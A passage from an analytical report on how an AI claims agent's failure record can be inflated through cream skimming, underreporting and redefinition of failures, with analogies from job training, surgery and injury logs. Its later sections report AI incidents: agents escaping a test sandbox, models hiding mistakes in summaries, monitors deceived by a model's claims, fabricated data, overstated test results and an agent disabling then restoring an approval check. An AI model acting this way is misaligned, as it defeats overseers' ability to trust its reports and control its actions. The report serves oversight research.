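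On these figures, selection cut the share of trainees without a job by about a quarter, from 38% to 29%. Anderson and colleagues point out that this is less than some critics had claimed. Cutting the claims agent's failure rate by a quarter would raise its pass probability from 3.0% to about 7%, so even moderate selection could matter at a strict gate.

Other work suggests that agencies had less influence, or less desire to use it. Courty and colleagues cite Heckman and Smith's finding that most selection happened before people applied, for example because many eligible people didn't know about the programme. They also cite a study in which caseworkers were more likely to enrol the applicants with the worst job prospects, apparently because they wanted to help those in greatest need. But Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, reviewed the research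 and concluded that most of the evidence pointed to cream skimming and other strategic responses.

Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that cream skimming had only a small effect on the programme's efficiency. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) used data from an experiment at 16 training centres and reported that it may even have produced a small gain. These findings are consistent with the Tennessee result, because efficiency depends on how much training raises people's earnings, and the people who find work easily may also benefit most from training. The placement rate can still be a poor guide to how an agency would do with other trainees, which is what an insurer would want to know about its agent.

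The combination of a threshold and freedom to choose carries over to AI, but the caseworkers' sympathy for the hardest cases probably doesn't. A claims team has little reason to seek out difficult work for an agent, unless its members fear for their jobs and want the agent to fail.

### Surgeons and their death rates

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill patients were. Bypass surgery is usually planned in advance, so surgeons and hospitals can decline a patient who is likely to do badly.

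Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied older patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They measured illness by each patient's hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year. To check whether people in the two states were simply becoming healthier, they also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, since hospitals could hardly choose their patients in an emergency.

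After publication began, bypass patients in the two states were between 3.7% and 5.3% less ill than the trend elsewhere would have predicted. Heart-attack patients showed no such difference. Surgeons operated on more heart-attack patients than before, but the whole increase came from people who had not been in hospital the previous year. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

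Recorded results for bypass patients improved, with deaths within a year falling by about one percentage point. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to healthier patients, though earlier researchers had taken similar figures as evidence of better care. Among all heart-attack patients, deaths did not fall and may have risen by nearly half a point, from a base of 33%, though that estimate was only marginally significant. Among those who were already ill before their heart attack, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%.

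Adjusting for illness didn't prevent this, partly because doctors have information that the database lacks. Two patients may both have diabetes on file, but the doctor can see which case is severe. Another reason is that weak hospitals have more to gain from avoiding very ill patients, if a hospital's quality matters most for those patients. Weak claims agents likewise have more to gain from avoiding hard claims. On the full mix of claims, a competitor that fails on 1% of hard claims instead of 5%, and is no better on routine ones, would pass the insurer's gate 34% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the original agent. On routine claims alone, both would pass 55% of the time.

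Dranove and colleagues add that a few unlucky deaths could ruin a surgeon's reputation, especially if the surgeon had performed few operations. An insurer that allows its agent no failures creates the same kind of risk, because each hard claim has a 5% chance of ending the agent's run, twenty-five times the risk of a routine claim.

The study also found a benefit, in that severely ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. The results cover at most the first four years of publication, and hospitals might have responded differently over a longer period. The misleading death rate is a closer parallel to claims handling than the harm to patients, which is only loosely relevant because a diverted claim goes to a person who may settle it better than the agent would.

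### When a selected record is still informative

Selection doesn't always leave an evaluator worse off. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees random results with one who sees the same number of results after someone has picked the best from a larger batch. The second evaluator knows about the selection and the size of the batch. Similarly, candidates in the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teaching posts, draw two subjects at random and choose the one they prefer.

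Take the case of a single result, $x = \theta + \varepsilon$, where $\theta$ is true ability and $\varepsilon$ is luck. Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution of luck, so that a random result is below $x$ with probability $F(x-\theta)$. The best of $k$ results is below $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability

$$F(x-\theta)^k.$$

Picking the best result raises the expected score, but an evaluator who knows $k$ can correct for that. How much the evaluator learns then depends on how widely the best results vary from one batch to another. If luck follows a normal distribution, exceptionally good luck is rare, and the best results are close together. The standard deviation of the best of ten is 0.59 times that of a single random result, so the evaluator learns more from the selected result than from a random one. If luck follows an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper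 tail, the standard deviation is 1.24 times as large, and the evaluator learns less.

A larger batch always helps the evaluator if the curve $\ln(-\ln F)$ bends downward everywhere, and always hurts if it bends upward everywhere. The curve is a straight line for one distribution, the Gumbel, and selection then makes no difference. Di Tillio and colleagues prove a similar theorem for several selected results, under a stricter condition. They also show that when luck is normally distributed, an evaluator who sees the best of an ever larger batch eventually learns the candidate's true ability.

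An insurer would benefit from any of this only if it knew about the selection. If luck is normally distributed and the insurer mistook the best of ten results for a random one, it would overrate the agent by about 1.5 standard deviations. A gate that requires 300 tasks without a failure doesn't correct for selection. It also reduces each result to success or failure, so the insurer loses the detailed scores that make a selected result informative.

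The model also assumes that every question is equally difficult in advance. Di Tillio and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and add that examiners find such questions hard to write. Their favourable result therefore applies to a developer that shows its agent's best work on comparable claims, but not to one that replaces hard claims with routine ones. The result also depends on how the developer selects. If luck is normally distributed, an evaluator is better off seeing the best of a fixed batch than random results, but worse off seeing only results above a cut-off.

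In the model, the candidate must submit a fixed number of results. According to an older economic argument, candidates who may submit as many as they like will disclose everything, because the evaluator assumes the worst about whatever is missing. An insurer with a full list of incoming claims could likewise treat each claim missing from the record as a possible failure. The claims team would then have to account for the 75 claims it sent elsewhere.

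### AI agents that choose their own work

Some AI agents may be able to choose which tasks they accept. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes markets in which people and AI agents delegate work to one another. An agent with a good reputation would face less monitoring and could act with little intervention, while a less trusted agent would need approval or have a limit on the value of its transactions. One way to store a reputation is a public ledger that nobody can alter. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could still inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

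The ledger protects each entry once it is written, but doesn't affect which tasks the agent accepts. The paper warns that an agent could decline difficult tasks, but doesn't measure how often this happens. It is plausible even for an agent with no plan to deceive anyone. If a developer trains an agent to raise its success rate on accepted tasks, the agent can easily do so by declining the difficult ones.

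Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a separate record for each kind of work. In their example, an agent that has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate competes for a security audit against an agent that has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 audits. The first agent would probably rank higher on a single overall score. Their system would ignore the debugging and compare only the audits, giving more weight to those checked by human experts than to those checked by an automated scanner. The proposal is conceptual and has not been tested on real agents. It would stop an agent from using easy work of one kind as evidence for another kind, but an agent could still choose the easiest security audits.

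### Adjusting for difficulty

The job-training programme tried to correct for easy cases by changing the standard itself. Courty and colleagues give a simplified formula, which in general form is

$$M = m_0 - \sum_j \beta_j x_j.$$

Here $M$ is the employment rate an agency had to reach, $m_0$ is a baseline, $x_j$ is the share of its trainees in group $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the allowance for that group. For example, an agency faced a lower standard if many of its trainees had not finished high school. Officials estimated the allowances from the results of earlier trainees. In 1993 the baseline was 86%, and the adjusted standards ranged from 74% down to 37%.

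When the allowance for a group increased, agencies enrolled more people from it, even though the system used 24 yes-or-no characteristics and could in principle distinguish more than 16 million types of trainee. The additional people did worse in the job market than the people agencies were already enrolling from that group. This suggests that caseworkers had been picking the strongest members of each group, using information that the formula lacked. Courty and colleagues think the adjustment may also explain why some earlier studies found so little cream skimming, because it had removed part of the incentive.

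An insurer could adjust the agent's record by calculating separate failure rates for routine and hard claims, then weighting them to match the full mix of 80% routine and 20% hard. This works only if the record contains enough hard claims, and if it contains none, the insurer can't calculate a failure rate for them. Suppose the agent completes 300 claims without a failure, but only 30 of them are hard. An agent that never failed on routine claims and failed on 9.5% of hard ones would have a one in twenty chance of producing that record. Its failure rate on the full mix would be 1.9%, nearly twice the upper limit of about 1% that the rule of three gives for 300 random claims without a failure.

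The insurer also has to decide which claims count as hard. If it relies on the judgement of experienced handlers, it may misjudge what is difficult for the agent. A long file can be tiring for a person but easy for software, while a short claim with an unusual exclusion may be easy for a person but hard for software. An operator who learns where these differences lie can choose claims that look hard but that the agent nearly always gets right. The job-training officials could estimate difficulty from the results of hundreds of agencies, but an insurer with one agent has much less evidence.

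Whoever rates the difficulty of the claims can also inflate the ratings. Suppose the insurer compares the agent with human handlers who fail on 0.2% of routine claims and 5% of hard ones, the same rates as the agent. With 240 routine and 60 hard claims, the insurer would expect the handlers to fail on about 3.5, which is about how many the agent fails on. If the claims team labels 60 of the routine claims as hard, the expected number rises to about 6.4, and the agent seems to make little more than half as many mistakes as a person. Its failure rate on "hard" claims also appears to fall from 5% to 2.6%. The team hasn't changed any outcome, and it can probably defend each new label by finding something complicated about the claim.

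The agent's chance of passing also depends on when claims are rated. If the gate covers only routine claims, the agent should pass 55% of the time. But if the team can reclassify claims as hard after the agent gets them wrong, the team can remove every failure from the routine record, and the agent is certain to pass. An insurer can prevent this by rating each claim when it arrives and not allowing the rating to change.

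## Failures that go unseen, unreported or misreported

Even if the insurer rules out selection by sending the agent every claim that arrives, the record can still look too good. A wrong payment is recorded as an error only if someone notices it, reports it and describes it accurately.

### From an injury to an entry in the log

Researchers on workplace safety have studied the same problem for decades. Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, use a *filter model* that Webb and colleagues developed in Australia. A filter is a partial barrier between one step of reporting and the next. In the United States, an injury reaches the official statistics only if the worker realises they are hurt, connects the injury with their job, decides it is worth reporting, and tells a supervisor. The supervisor must accept that the injury is genuine, and the worker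 must need medical treatment, lighter duties or a day off. The supervisor must then enter the case in a log required by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics must include that log in its annual survey.

A claims agent's errors pass through a similar chain.

| Where the failure drops out | Workplace injury | Claims agent |
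|---|---|---|
| Nobody detects it | A worker blames an aching wrist on age | A handler approves a wrong payment without reading the policy |
| Someone notices but doesn't report it | A worker fears losing their job | A handler corrects the payment and moves on |
| Someone reports it but it goes no further | A supervisor doesn't log the case | A team leader leaves it out of the count |
| Someone reports it falsely | A supervisor logs a serious injury as a minor one | A team leader logs a wrong payment as a late one |

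In the formula for the recorded failure rate, an undetected failure lowers the detection factor $d_i$, and an unreported or withheld one lowers the entry factor $e_i$. A false description may make a failure look less serious without changing the count.

Small losses in noticing and recording errors can together have about the same effect as one person deliberately deleting half of them. Suppose handlers notice 80% of the agent's errors, report 80% of those they notice, and the team leader enters 80% of those they report. The record then contains 51% of the errors, and the agent passes the gate 17% of the time instead of 3.0%.

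Webb and colleagues expected the injuries that pass each filter to be "fewer and more severe". The agent's record would likewise contain mostly conspicuous errors, which matters most after the insurer relaxes review. Suppose half the errors are overpayments, which nobody complains about, and one underpaid claimant in five complains. Under 5% review, staff find about six of the 116 errors in 10,000 claims, as before, and complaints reveal about 11 more. If the insurer divides those 17 errors by 10,000 claims, the recorded failure rate drops from 1.16% to 0.17%, although the agent is no better. The insurer can avoid this mistake by dividing the six errors by the 500 claims that staff checked, which gives 1.2%.

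Errors can also surface too late to be counted in the record. At 210,000 claims a year, the agent could finish 300 claims in about half a day, before any claimant had received a wrong payment and complained. Unless the insurer waits for complaints, the record will include only the errors that reviewers notice at the time.

### What injury logs leave out

Researchers find out how much is missing from the logs by comparing them with another source, such as medical records or claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work. Azaroff and colleagues collected many of these comparisons.

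| Workplaces | Compared with | Missing from the logs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 manufacturing sites in two states, 1987 | Findings of OSHA officers | About 10% of all cases and 25% of those with lost workdays |
| More than 250 sites outside construction, 1998 | A study commissioned by OSHA | 11% of all cases and 22–23% of those with lost workdays |
| 16 semiconductor sites | The industry's own health records | 40% of recordable cases |
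| A car manufacturer's plants, 1984–1987 | Other records of the same workers | 20–80% of disorders caused by repeated strain |

The semiconductor companies were large and unusually committed to keeping good safety records. In a random sample of 416 cases from their health system, 101 belonged in the official logs, and the logs contained 61 of them. If the claims team recorded the same share of the agent's failures, the agent would pass 12% of the time.

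The two government checks seem to contradict the filter model, because the logs omitted a larger share of the serious cases. This is probably because some employers recorded the injury but not the lost days, so the case stayed in the total but moved to a milder category.

Other comparisons show far larger gaps. In two large car plants, the rate of sudden injuries was four to five times as high in medical records as in the logs, and the rate of arm and hand disorders from repeated strain was 68 to 93 times as high. Part of this gap probably reflects minor complaints that employers didn't have to log. But strain injuries are also harder to recognise, because they build up slowly and no single event marks them. An AI agent that slightly underpays every claim of one type could cause a failure that is hard to recognise for the same reasons.

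Surveys of workers show that some injuries and illnesses go unreported even earlier in the chain. Pransky and colleagues studied 98 employees at several industrial sites. Work-related problems had caused 30% of them to lose time or work under restrictions, but fewer than 5% had officially reported one. Of 108 hospital cleaning and maintenance workers in Baltimore who had been injured in the previous year, 39% had left at least one injury unreported. Many said the injury was too minor or that they didn't want to seem careless. *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a review of 20 studies, found that between 20% and 91% of affected workers didn't report their injury or illness to management or a compensation programme.

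*Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness* (Marcum, Chin and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that the official survey misses 20–70% of cases of work-related injury or illness when compared with compensation data. Compensation data also miss cases, so the comparison understates the problem.

Researchers can estimate what both sources missed by looking at how far they overlap. If one source lists $n_1$ cases, an independent source lists $n_2$, and $m$ cases appear on both lists, the estimated total is

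$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose two handlers separately check the same batch of the agent's claims. One finds eight errors, the other finds six, and four of the errors are the same. The estimated total is $8 \times 6 / 4 = 12$. The handlers found ten different errors between them, so two probably escaped both. The estimate is too low if both handlers tend to overlook the same kind of error. An insurer can't use the method if the second handler sees only the errors that the first one found, as seems to have happened with the second physician in Utah.

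Using this approach, Morse and colleagues estimated that Connecticut had 14,686 cases of work-related arm, hand and shoulder disorders in 1995. The state's compensation agency had received reports of 5.4% of them.

These percentages don't apply to AI. An injured worker risks their wages or job by speaking up, while a person who reports an agent's error usually risks less. Software can also log every action it takes, so the evidence survives even if nobody mentions the failure. The chain of steps still applies, because a person or another program has to recognise that a logged action was wrong.

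### How much of this do rewards cause?

Many workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported even when nobody gains from a clean record. Wuellner and Bonauto (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between employer recordkeeping and underreporting in the BLS Survey*, interviewed people who kept injury records for employers in Washington State and found that 90% didn't comply with the record-keeping rules. Michigan law requires doctors to report occupational illness, but a study of asthma cases estimated that only 0.7% of the state's roughly 30,000 physicians did so. Most had never heard of the forms or had never submitted one. Not reporting saved these doctors some paperwork, but they presumably gained nothing from low illness figures.

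There is also evidence that people hide injuries to obtain a reward or avoid a penalty. A 1987 National Academy of Sciences report found serious and wilful underreporting at several of the largest US corporations. Companies wanted to avoid inspections, their plants competed to show low injury rates, and supervisors got better evaluations when the numbers were low. At the sites Pransky and colleagues studied, management aimed for no reported injuries and rewarded low numbers. In a 2009 survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said employers or workers had pressed them to give too little treatment, so that nobody would have to record the injury.

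This evidence establishes a motive, but doesn't measure how many more injuries go unreported because of rewards. In 2012, the GAO estimated that a quarter of US manufacturers ran safety incentive programmes, but it found only two studies that tested whether the programmes affected reporting. Neither found a relationship. Experts and industry officials told the GAO that rewards for low injury rates could discourage reporting. Two studies are too few to rule out such an effect. The experts' view is plausible, but it doesn't measure the effect.

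Managers' attitudes may matter as much as explicit rewards. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared the injury logs of 38 contractors on a large construction site with medical claims from an insurance programme that covered them all. Each year the logs included 3.11 injuries per 100 workers and left out another 10.90 eligible injuries. They also surveyed 1,390 employees about safety climate, roughly how important people at a company believe safety is to it. Contractors with a poor climate left out 81% of eligible injuries, compared with 47% for those with a good one. If the claims agent left out the same shares, it would have a 52% and a 16% chance of passing, respectively. However, contractors with a poor climate may have differed in other ways, and the later review of 20 studies found inconsistent results on safety climate.

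An insurer should therefore expect some failures to be missing from its records even before it offers any reward. It could measure the missing share by having an independent team recheck old claims, and should repeat the check after announcing the gate. If the missing share has grown, the insurer will have the kind of before-and-after evidence that research on workplace injuries mostly lacks.

### The Cruise crash

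On October 2, 2023, a human-driven vehicle in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise later accepted this account in an agreement with federal prosecutors, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024).

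The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in a video call, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a recording that included it, but that part didn't play because of technical difficulties. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although NHTSA's rules required the report to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but it never corrected the written account, even in another report ten days after the crash.

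The omitted dragging was the most informative part of the event about Cruise's software. A human driver had caused the pedestrian to land in front of the car, but the software then moved the car with her underneath. A record that only counted crashes would have shown one crash whether or not the dragging was reported, so the omission limited what NHTSA could learn from the event without changing the count.

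Every sentence in a report that omits a failure can be true, so the omission resembles curating a record more than inventing one. Prosecutors still charged Cruise over such an omission, accusing it of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation.

*NHTSA* (Chapman, 2024), an Associated Press article, describes the regulatory consequences. California regulators said the cars endangered the public, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's licence to carry passengers in driverless cars. Cruise then suspended driverless operations nationwide. A month after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, submit a plan for better crash reporting, and meet the agency every quarter. The order lasts two years, and NHTSA can extend it for a third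 year.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted the criminal charge under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets the company avoid prosecution if it keeps to the terms for three years. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance programme, and report on the programme to prosecutors each year. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings, and ensuring that the employees it held responsible no longer worked there.

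Cruise is the closest case to the subject of this report, because it already had autonomy and could lose it. It admitted trying to influence an investigation, but neither account of the penalties gives protecting the licence as a reason for leaving out the dragging. The two fines totalled $2 million. Losing permission to run driverless cars probably cost Cruise far more, though California acted after a serious crash and might have withdrawn the licence even if Cruise had reported everything.

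### What AI developers missed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study by two Georgetown University researchers, describes how warnings failed to produce action. An OpenAI team noticed problematic behaviour in late May and escalated it, but didn't get an adequate response. Hugging Face's security software linked the early signals together as an attack, but didn't rate the alert as urgent enough to summon the on-call staff. In both organisations the failure was partly visible, but the information didn't reach anyone who would act on it.

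When a task involves more text than a model can handle at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, some copies of the model wrote instructions into these summaries to hide their mistakes. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that a monitor covering 20% of samples detected the behaviour six weeks later.

If a perfect monitor checks a random 20% of samples, its chance of seeing at least one of $k$ failures is

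$$1 - 0.8^k.$$

With 20% coverage, the chance of catching at least one failure is 20% if there is a single failure, 89% if there are ten and 99% if there are twenty. Partial coverage is therefore much more likely to catch frequent failures than rare ones. The instructions to hide mistakes weren't very rare. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, a Romanian news report, says that OpenAI found this kind of behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored, or about one in 47. Unless the behaviour was much rarer at first, 20% coverage doesn't explain a six-week delay. Perhaps nobody was looking for it yet.

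Partial monitoring would matter much more at a strict gate. If reviewers checked a random 20% of the claims agent's 300 claims and the insurer counted the other 240 as successes, the agent would pass 50% of the time. The insurer should count only the 60 checked claims. If reviewers found no failures in those, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 5% on the agent's failure rate.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, missed an incident because its first search was incomplete. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet from a supposedly sealed test. It reported three incidents on July 30. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, it found transcripts that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth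 incident, from January.

Anthropic says it first used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. It is considerably better evidence than the first search, but it still relied on a Claude model to judge the behaviour of Claude models.

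Anthropic tested whether new monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the worst one, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the open internet. The model had repeatedly described its environment as simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A reviewer who sees only an agent's explanation of a disputed insurance claim could be misled in the same way, because the explanation may repeat the agent's error.

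### Incidents disclosed late

A company can detect a failure and not disclose it. In September 2026 outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, relaying Reuters, adds that OpenAI officials had known about it and chosen not to publish. OpenAI said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, a defence that depends on how a company defines an incident.

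On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. In the oldest case, from October 2025, a model couldn't find a source it needed, so it uploaded a file to a public website and tried to cite it. The public learned of this eleven months later. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered another of the six cases ten days after it occurred on May 15, and one from July 18 after about three weeks. Most of the delay in publishing the May case therefore came after OpenAI had detected it.

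The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened. Some delay is reasonable, since a company has to work out what happened, and early accounts can be wrong. Anthropic, for instance, first described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour, then withdrew that view in September after further analysis. OpenAI's new framework lets it publish before an investigation is complete, but its own senior safety staff still decide which cases to investigate.

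Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the organisation running an agent also controls the record, the labels and the timing. They contrast this with a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic and reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Readers can calculate a failure rate because the Institute published the total number of runs, but the rate applies only to tests that deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. OpenAI's six reports give no such total, and the company warns against using them to estimate how often misalignment occurs.

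None of these accounts links a delay to a reward of autonomy or mentions a gate that depended on the number of incidents. Most of the agents were in training or under evaluation. A developer may also stay silent to avoid embarrassment or legal trouble, or because staff consider an event unimportant. But a developer that controls disclosure would still control it if a gate depended on the number of incidents.

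### Agents that misreport their own work

An agent's own reports can also put false entries in the record. On May 15, 2026, an internal OpenAI model was looking for earnings figures for a particular county. It found a leaked access key online and used it, but still couldn't get the data. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, it then supplied nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart on the website. A record based on the agent's own account would list this as a completed task.

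Coding agents sometimes tell users that tests have passed when they haven't run them. An AI judge found that agents severely overstated their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design choices, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each question and saved them all in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

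The judge also found severe cases of agents weakening the checks on their work in about 2% of sessions. One agent wanted to merge its code into a project that required another person's approval. It switched off the requirement, merged the code, and switched the requirement back on. Anyone who looked only at the project's settings afterwards would have thought the approval rule had applied.

At a rate of 2%, 300 sessions would contain about six severe overstatements. If the record were based on the agent's own reports, all six could be counted as successes. The operator would then have a false record without having made anything up. The 2% is only a rough guide, because the judge was an AI model and the sessions weren't a random sample of all coding work.

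There is no evidence that these agents were trying to earn autonomy. OpenAI hypothesizes that answers that hid mistakes received higher scores in GPT-5.6 Sol's training, and that this reinforcement contributed to the deceptive summaries seen there. If so, a developer who trains the claims agent on its own reports of success could teach it to misreport, even if no one at the insurer distorts the record.

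### Why a rise in reports is ambiguous

A rise in recorded failures can mean that a system has become worse or that people have become better at reporting. Suppose the claims team at first records half of the agent's errors. The developer then cuts the true failure rate by a fifth, from 1.16% to 0.93%, while better checking raises the recorded share to 80%. The recorded failure rate rises by more than a quarter, from 0.58% to 0.74%, even though the agent has improved.

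Anthropic's count rose from three incidents to four because it searched more transcripts, not because Claude had broken into another system. In Massachusetts, doctors reported fewer cases of work-related carpal tunnel syndrome as more time passed since the authorities had posted reminders of the reporting rules, which suggests the number of reports depended partly on the reminders.

A fall in recorded failures is equally hard to interpret. The number of injuries US employers recorded per worker fell sharply over the 1990s. In *Wounding the Messenger*, Azaroff, Lax and colleagues argue that part of the decline probably occurred because insecure jobs and falling wages made some workers less willing to report injuries. OpenAI found the deceptive instructions in 0.27% of monitored summaries from training GPT-6 Astra, compared with 2.15% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower figure may reflect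 a real improvement, but it can also mean that the behaviour has become harder to see. In experiments cited by Lemieux and Abouzeid, penalising models for what they wrote in their reasoning made the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

An evaluator can look for an outcome that is hard to hide. Small US firms report relatively few injuries, but some studies find that they have higher death rates than large firms, which suggests that they keep poorer records. Other researchers have found that small workplaces really are less hazardous. Deaths are useful here because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts them separately. *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* explains that the Bureau has published a comprehensive count every year since 1992, after concern that its survey couldn't provide one. Successful appeals and court cases could provide a similar check on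 the claims agent, although they would appear months later.

The mix of serious and minor errors can also help the insurer tell better reporting from a worse agent. If people usually report serious errors and often ignore minor ones, better reporting will mainly add reports of minor errors, while a worse agent will produce more of both. The insurer could treat a rise in reported minor errors, with no rise in serious ones, as a sign of better reporting. It would have to judge the severity of each error from the claim file, since a team that wants a clean record can also describe serious errors as minor.

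## Changing what counts as a failure

A claims team can notice every error, describe each one accurately and still decide that some aren't failures. *Redefinition* means changing the counting rule, or interpreting it loosely in an awkward case, so that fewer real failures are recorded. In the formula for the recorded failure rate, redefinition lowers $c_i$, the chance that a detected failure is counted as one.

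The team can change what counts as a failure in several ways. It can raise the severity threshold, so that only payments wrong by more than $1,000 count. It can leave out near misses, the errors that someone caught before they did harm. It can blame a partner that supplied bad data or a customer who filled in the form wrongly. It can also keep the rule and reclassify individual events, or change the denominator. If the agent takes twenty actions to settle a claim, a failure rate of 1.16% per claim becomes 0.058% per action.

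Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the agent's errors before the insurer pays, and the team stops counting those errors as failures. The recorded failure rate falls from 1.16% to 0.35%, and the pass probability rises from 3.0% to 35%. The 70% is invented, as are the other shares in this table.

| Failures that still count | Share of all failures | Recorded failure rate | Pass probability |
|---|---|---|---|
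| All | 100% | 1.16% | 3.0% |
| Those not caused by an outside scanning company | 75% | 0.87% | 7% |
| Those over $1,000 | 40% | 0.46% | 25% |
| Those nobody caught before payment | 30% | 0.35% | 35% |
| Those over $1,000 that nobody caught (if size and detection are unrelated) | 12% | 0.14% | 66% |

A failure count that leaves out near misses measures the combined performance of the agent and its reviewers. Leaving them out is reasonable in that the insurer cares about wrong payments, and under full review it makes only about 35 per 10,000 claims. But the insurer wants to use that figure to justify removing most of the reviewers. Once they check only 5% of claims, the insurer will make about 112 wrong payments per 10,000, even if reviewers still catch 70% of the errors in the claims they see.

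A count of harmful outcomes can also miss serious misconduct. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents invented identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that this did no harm only because the maintainer refused.

Reclassifying single events takes less effort than changing the rule, because each decision concerns one claim and nobody has to propose or defend a new rule. If the team can explain away one failure per run, the probability of passing rises to 14%, and if it can explain away two, to 32%.

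The team also has to decide what counts as one failure. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat a departure from a rule by a coordinated group of agents as a single incident, so the July attack on Hugging Face counts as one, although about 700 agents took part. This definition suits a study of why incidents happen, but the resulting count would be a poor numerator for a failure rate per agent.

### Telling a refinement from a redefinition

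Counting rules sometimes have to change. The insurer's rule may not cover a claimant who withdraws halfway through, or it may give a late letter the same weight as a wrong payment. To judge whether a change is an honest refinement, an outsider can ask whether the team settled on the new rule before it knew the results, whether it recounted the old record under the new rule, and whether it would have made the change if doing so had raised the failure count.

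A rule fixed beforehand can still be lenient, but the team can't tailor it to the failures that occurred. Recounting earlier results under a new rule matters because the change of rule can look like progress. If the team reports 1.16% for one quarter under the old rule and 0.35% for the next under the new one, the agent's failure rate seems to have fallen by 70%. A recount of the earlier quarter under the new rule would also give 0.35%, which would show that the rate hadn't changed.

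Nobody can observe whether the team would have made a change that raised the count, but its past changes are some evidence. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower the count, five changes would all lower it about 3% of the time. Five reductions wouldn't prove bad faith, because a cautious team may start with a rule that counts too many things as failures and then narrow it in good faith.

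### Stitches and bandages

A clear rule that everyone knows in advance can still distort a record if people adjust events to fit it. US employers must log a work injury if it needs medical treatment beyond first aid or meets another condition, such as lost workdays. Stitches count as medical treatment, but a butterfly bandage counts as first aid. The same painkiller is first aid at over-the-counter strength and medical treatment at prescription strength.

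An employer that wants a clean log therefore has a reason to influence the doctor, which is why more than a third of the practitioners in the Government Accountability Office's 2009 survey reported pressure to undertreat. Employers can also downgrade the cases they record, and some probably did so by leaving out the lost workdays.

None of this evidence shows how many injuries employers moved below the first-aid line. The same can happen with AI wherever someone can influence the severity that the rule measures. With a $1,000 threshold, a claims handler could correct an $1,800 overpayment as two $900 errors, and neither would count.

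### California's disengagement reports

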